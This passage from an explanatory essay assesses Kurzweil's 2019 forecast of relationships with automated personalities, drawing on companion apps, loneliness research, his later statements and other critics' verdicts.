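Later studies had similar results for text but not for speech. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers expected Finnish judges to detect a model because of the language and culture. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, their true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Machines were still much easier to detect in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly identified 84 percent of human-machine dialogues.

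### Phones instead of lenses

Kurzweil was most clearly wrong about the equipment. He predicted that by 2019 people would routinely wear displays that projected images onto the retina, and that a simulated environment for touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". Neither existed in 2019. Future and Cosmos (2019), the blog that flatly rejected the relationship forecast that year, reported no known use of such lens displays.

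People instead formed attachments through typed messages and voice on ordinary phones. Replika offers virtual and augmented reality, but as extras for subscribers.

Kurzweil still expected the same equipment in 2013, when he reviewed the film *Her* in *Our personal AI companions of the future*. In the film, a man falls in love with an operating system that has a voice but no body. Kurzweil called the lack of a body "an unrealistic notion", because lens displays could easily give the character a visible form and other devices could supply touch. He was right that adding a face is easy, and many companion apps now have one. But relationships with automated personalities needed far less hardware than he thought, and the film's voice in an earpiece was closer to what people use than his lenses were.

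### Whether companions make people withdraw

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier than other people, but it is hard to establish whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

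The random assignment doesn't establish the cause of that last finding, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have talked more. The trial can show the effects of a voice or a topic. For instance, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent on the chatbot. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

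De Freitas and colleagues cite experiments on loneliness, which De Freitas ran with other colleagues, as causal evidence of a more encouraging effect. Talking briefly to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the benefit recurred over a week of daily sessions.

These results are compatible. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening even if a year of such conversations leaves them with fewer friends. To test whether companions make people withdraw, researchers would have to assign some people to go without a companion for many months, then compare how much time each group spent with other people.

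### What Kurzweil has said since

Kurzweil doesn't appear to have graded this forecast himself. His detailed 2010 self-assessment covers his forecasts for 2009 and 2010, and he seems to have written no similar review for 2019. His later remarks show what he expected by then.

In his review of *Her*, Kurzweil expected an AI like Samantha in 2029 and only some of the film's simpler elements, including a shy and insulting video game character, around 2020. This suggests that his expectations for automated personalities in 2019 were fairly modest, at least by the time he saw the film. The review is dated January 2013, but he probably wrote it about a year later, since the film came out in December 2013 and the blog post *Kurzweil reviews Her* drew attention to the review in February 2014.

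In a June 2014 conference talk, Kurzweil seemed at first to push the forecast back by ten years. CNBC's *Computers will be like humans by 2029* (2014) reported him as saying that computers would reach human levels, "such as you can have a human relationship with them", in 15 years. The Times's *Search engines will be able to flirt with users by 2029* (2014) quoted the same remark as "an emotional relationship".

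If Kurzweil meant that nobody could have an emotional relationship with a computer before 2029, he had abandoned his forecast for 2019. But if he meant a relationship like one between two humans, he was repeating the book, which predicts personalities less subtle than humans first and human-level AI in 2029. CNBC's fuller account supports the second interpretation, because in it he explains that by human levels he meant emotional intelligence, including the ability to be funny, romantic and loving.

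In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the 2029 date, again predicting that AI would pass a demanding Turing test by then. The book also describes a chatbot that he and his daughter made from his late father's writings, so he has talked to a personality modelled on a real person. In a more recent talk, reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled that in 1999 he had first predicted human-level AI for 2029.

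### Later verdicts

Very few people seem to have revisited this sentence since companion apps spread. Summaries often make the claim stronger. In the book's promotional text, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces, the prediction is "Relationships with automated personalities who will be our teachers, companions, and lovers", with no date and without the word "beginning". Wikipedia's list of his predictions at one time described the relationships as "deep".

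*How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, a 2023 post on the blog indi.ca, is one of the few later assessments of the prediction. It marked the prediction wrong, saying that meaningful relationships with robots weren't "happening at all". But Kurzweil's sentence mentions neither robots nor meaning, and Replika's users had been mourning their companions earlier that year. Kurzweil also forecast that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test in trials that experts did not accept. The blogger thought this had come true, but only in 2023. Such reports had already appeared in June 2014, about a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and did not impress Kurzweil.

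Someone who thinks the forecast was right as written can cite the word "beginning" and the well-documented XiaoIce user. But a literal reading should cover the whole sentence, in which Kurzweil wrote that people would use automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers *and* lovers. There is little evidence from 2019 for teachers. There is more for caretakers, if that includes mental health support, because Woebot, a chatbot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, launched in 2017.

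Another view is that Kurzweil was right but several years early. This fits the wider picture well, since fluent conversation, easily written personas and serious disagreement about subtlety all arrived between about 2022 and 2025. An error of three to six years isn't large for a 20-year forecast. But on the weak reading the forecast had already come true by 2019, and Kurzweil never claimed the strong one. Allowing extra time is useful for judging his overall vision, but it can also make almost any forecast about a technology that keeps improving look correct.

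The remaining objection is Rennie's complaint that most of Kurzweil's predictions were too vague to deserve much credit. It has some force here because children were already mourning their Tamagotchis, toys containing a virtual pet, in the late 1990s. The best reply is that Kurzweil surrounded this prediction with details specific enough to be proved wrong, and several were. But that helps him only a little, because he was wrong about the boldest details, the lenses and the simulated touch.

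In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), the chess master and AI researcher David Levy predicted that by around 2050 love with robots would be as normal as love between humans, and that people would marry robots. His prediction was bolder than Kurzweil's because he expected such relationships to be common, though he allowed 43 years instead of 20. Levy argued that people who could love pets and virtual creatures could also love machines. The experience of companion app users gives this argument some support, but his forecast was about physical robots, and so far people have fallen in love mainly with software.
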